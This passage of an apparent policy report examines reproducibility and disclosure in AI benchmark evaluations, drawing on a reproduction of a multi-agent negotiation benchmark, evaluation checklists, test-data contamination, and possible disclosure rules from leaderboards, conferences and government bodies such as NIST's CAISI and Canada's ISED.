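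The most important disagreement with the original paper came from a new baseline in which one agent read the rules and proposed a deal alone. In many scenarios, it did about as well as six agents negotiating. It could guess what the other parties wanted from names such as "Environmental League" and the descriptions of the issues. This casts doubt on the original claim that the benchmark measures communication and negotiation. An exact rerun of the original code would not have revealed the problem.

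The reproduction also found a fault in the program, which could send agents' private plans to everyone if the agents tagged them incorrectly. The four smallest open-weight models broke the required message format in 39% to 67% of cases, while most larger models never did.

The model scores are dated, but they show why authors should state how they count unfinished runs. Llama 3.1 8B failed to finish one of its ten runs, and its reported success rate of 44% must be 4 out of 9, which excludes the unfinished run. Qwen 2.5 1.5B failed to finish six of ten, but its 30% must be 3 out of 10, which includes them. If the team had excluded unfinished runs for both models, Qwen would have scored 3 out of 4, or 75%, close to GPT-4o Mini's 80%.

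### Objections to checklists

Full disclosure doesn't make an experiment good. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the completeness score in *Evaluation Cards*, their system for collecting benchmark results and flagging missing information, measures "adequacy not rigor". But readers can find mistakes only in what authors disclose. For example, the mix-up over pipeline efficiency is visible because Yadav and colleagues printed the task counts beside it.

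Authors can also tick boxes without changing anything. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) describes a checklist that language-processing conferences built into their submission forms. Authors had to say whether their paper included each item but didn't have to include it, and the conferences didn't publish the answers with the papers.

In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) tested an automated assistant at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, on 234 papers whose authors volunteered. According to NeurIPS, when authors changed an answer after feedback, they more than doubled the length of their justification over half the time. This evidence is inconclusive, because longer answers could reflect better papers or just more text. Conferences can make empty answers harder to give by asking for a page number, file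 or hash instead of "yes".

Cost is a more serious problem, since detecting a five-point change can take over 1,000 runs per condition. *Best Practice* (2026) was written for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It recognises that these evaluators often have few resources, but leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

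Small research groups can still narrow their claims or randomise the order of listed actions without extra runs. They can also use their runs differently. If Yadav and colleagues used five runs per model throughout, their tests of game length and group size took 120 runs, while testing a second prompt layout on all eight models would have taken 40.

Prompt confidentiality, which companies may raise as an objection, doesn't explain most of the missing information. Reuel and colleagues found 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results. On average, developers gave 0.0% of the basic settings needed for a rerun (temperature and token limit), and outside evaluators gave 16.6%. Publishing those settings would reveal nothing about a prompt.

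For sensitive information, *What information should AI evaluators share?* from ISED (the Canadian government department that hosts the Canadian AI Safety Institute) suggests different levels of disclosure for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the model's developer. Under this approach, a company could publish a summary of its prompt and give the full text to a government evaluator.

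Published material can also end up in training data, and a model that has seen the test may score higher than it should. ISED recommends keeping some test data private, and warns that the risk falls substantially only when a large share is withheld. Unlike a published set of test questions, the prompt used by Yadav and colleagues reveals no answers, because the tasks are drawn at random, but a model could still learn to cooperate in this particular game. Authors could keep a second scenario private and report scores on both. Public bodies could also hold test data themselves. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US programme that does this, starting with models that process images and text.

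### Who could require disclosure

Leaderboards have the most direct control over reporting because they can reject incomplete entries. Evaluation Cards covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. Of its 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed for a rerun. The token limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Every agentic benchmark result lacked the evaluation plan and limits.

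Some of these gaps may come from how the team collected the data. Evaluation Cards draws on leaderboards and existing databases, so it may miss a setting that authors state only in an appendix. The gaps are still a concern because readers usually have nothing to compare a score with. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Several organisations had reported the same metric in 181 cases, and in 52% of those, their scores differed by more than the system's 5% threshold.

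Reuel and colleagues show readers what is missing but set no pass mark. A leaderboard could run the same check before accepting an entry.

Conferences can require evidence at submission and publish replications. The 2026 NeurIPS call for reproducibility papers includes work on AI agents and stress tests of benchmarks.

Public bodies have so far issued voluntary guidance. ISED asks evaluators to state the purpose of the evaluation, the method, the model version, settings such as temperature, the system and user prompts, the limitations and any conflicts of interest. It also asks for confidence intervals in almost all evaluations. Its guidance notes that complex systems need much more detail, but does not mention turn order, personas or unreadable replies.

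The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the US national standards institute. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 2026 on a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, which covers both language models and agents and has a section on reporting results. The international network's guide builds on this draft but leaves agent evaluations out of scope. For those, it refers readers to sources including the NIST draft and the paper that introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. The network's guide also advises evaluators who tune prompts to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results, which is useful for agents too. CAISI also encourages evaluators to explain how they reviewed agents' transcripts.

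Government purchasing could give vendors a stronger reason to follow this guidance. NIST mentions an agreement under which CAISI will support the General Services Administration, a US federal agency, in evaluating AI during procurement. A government buyer could require the first twelve items before accepting a vendor's benchmark score, and then rerun the benchmark with its own prompts.
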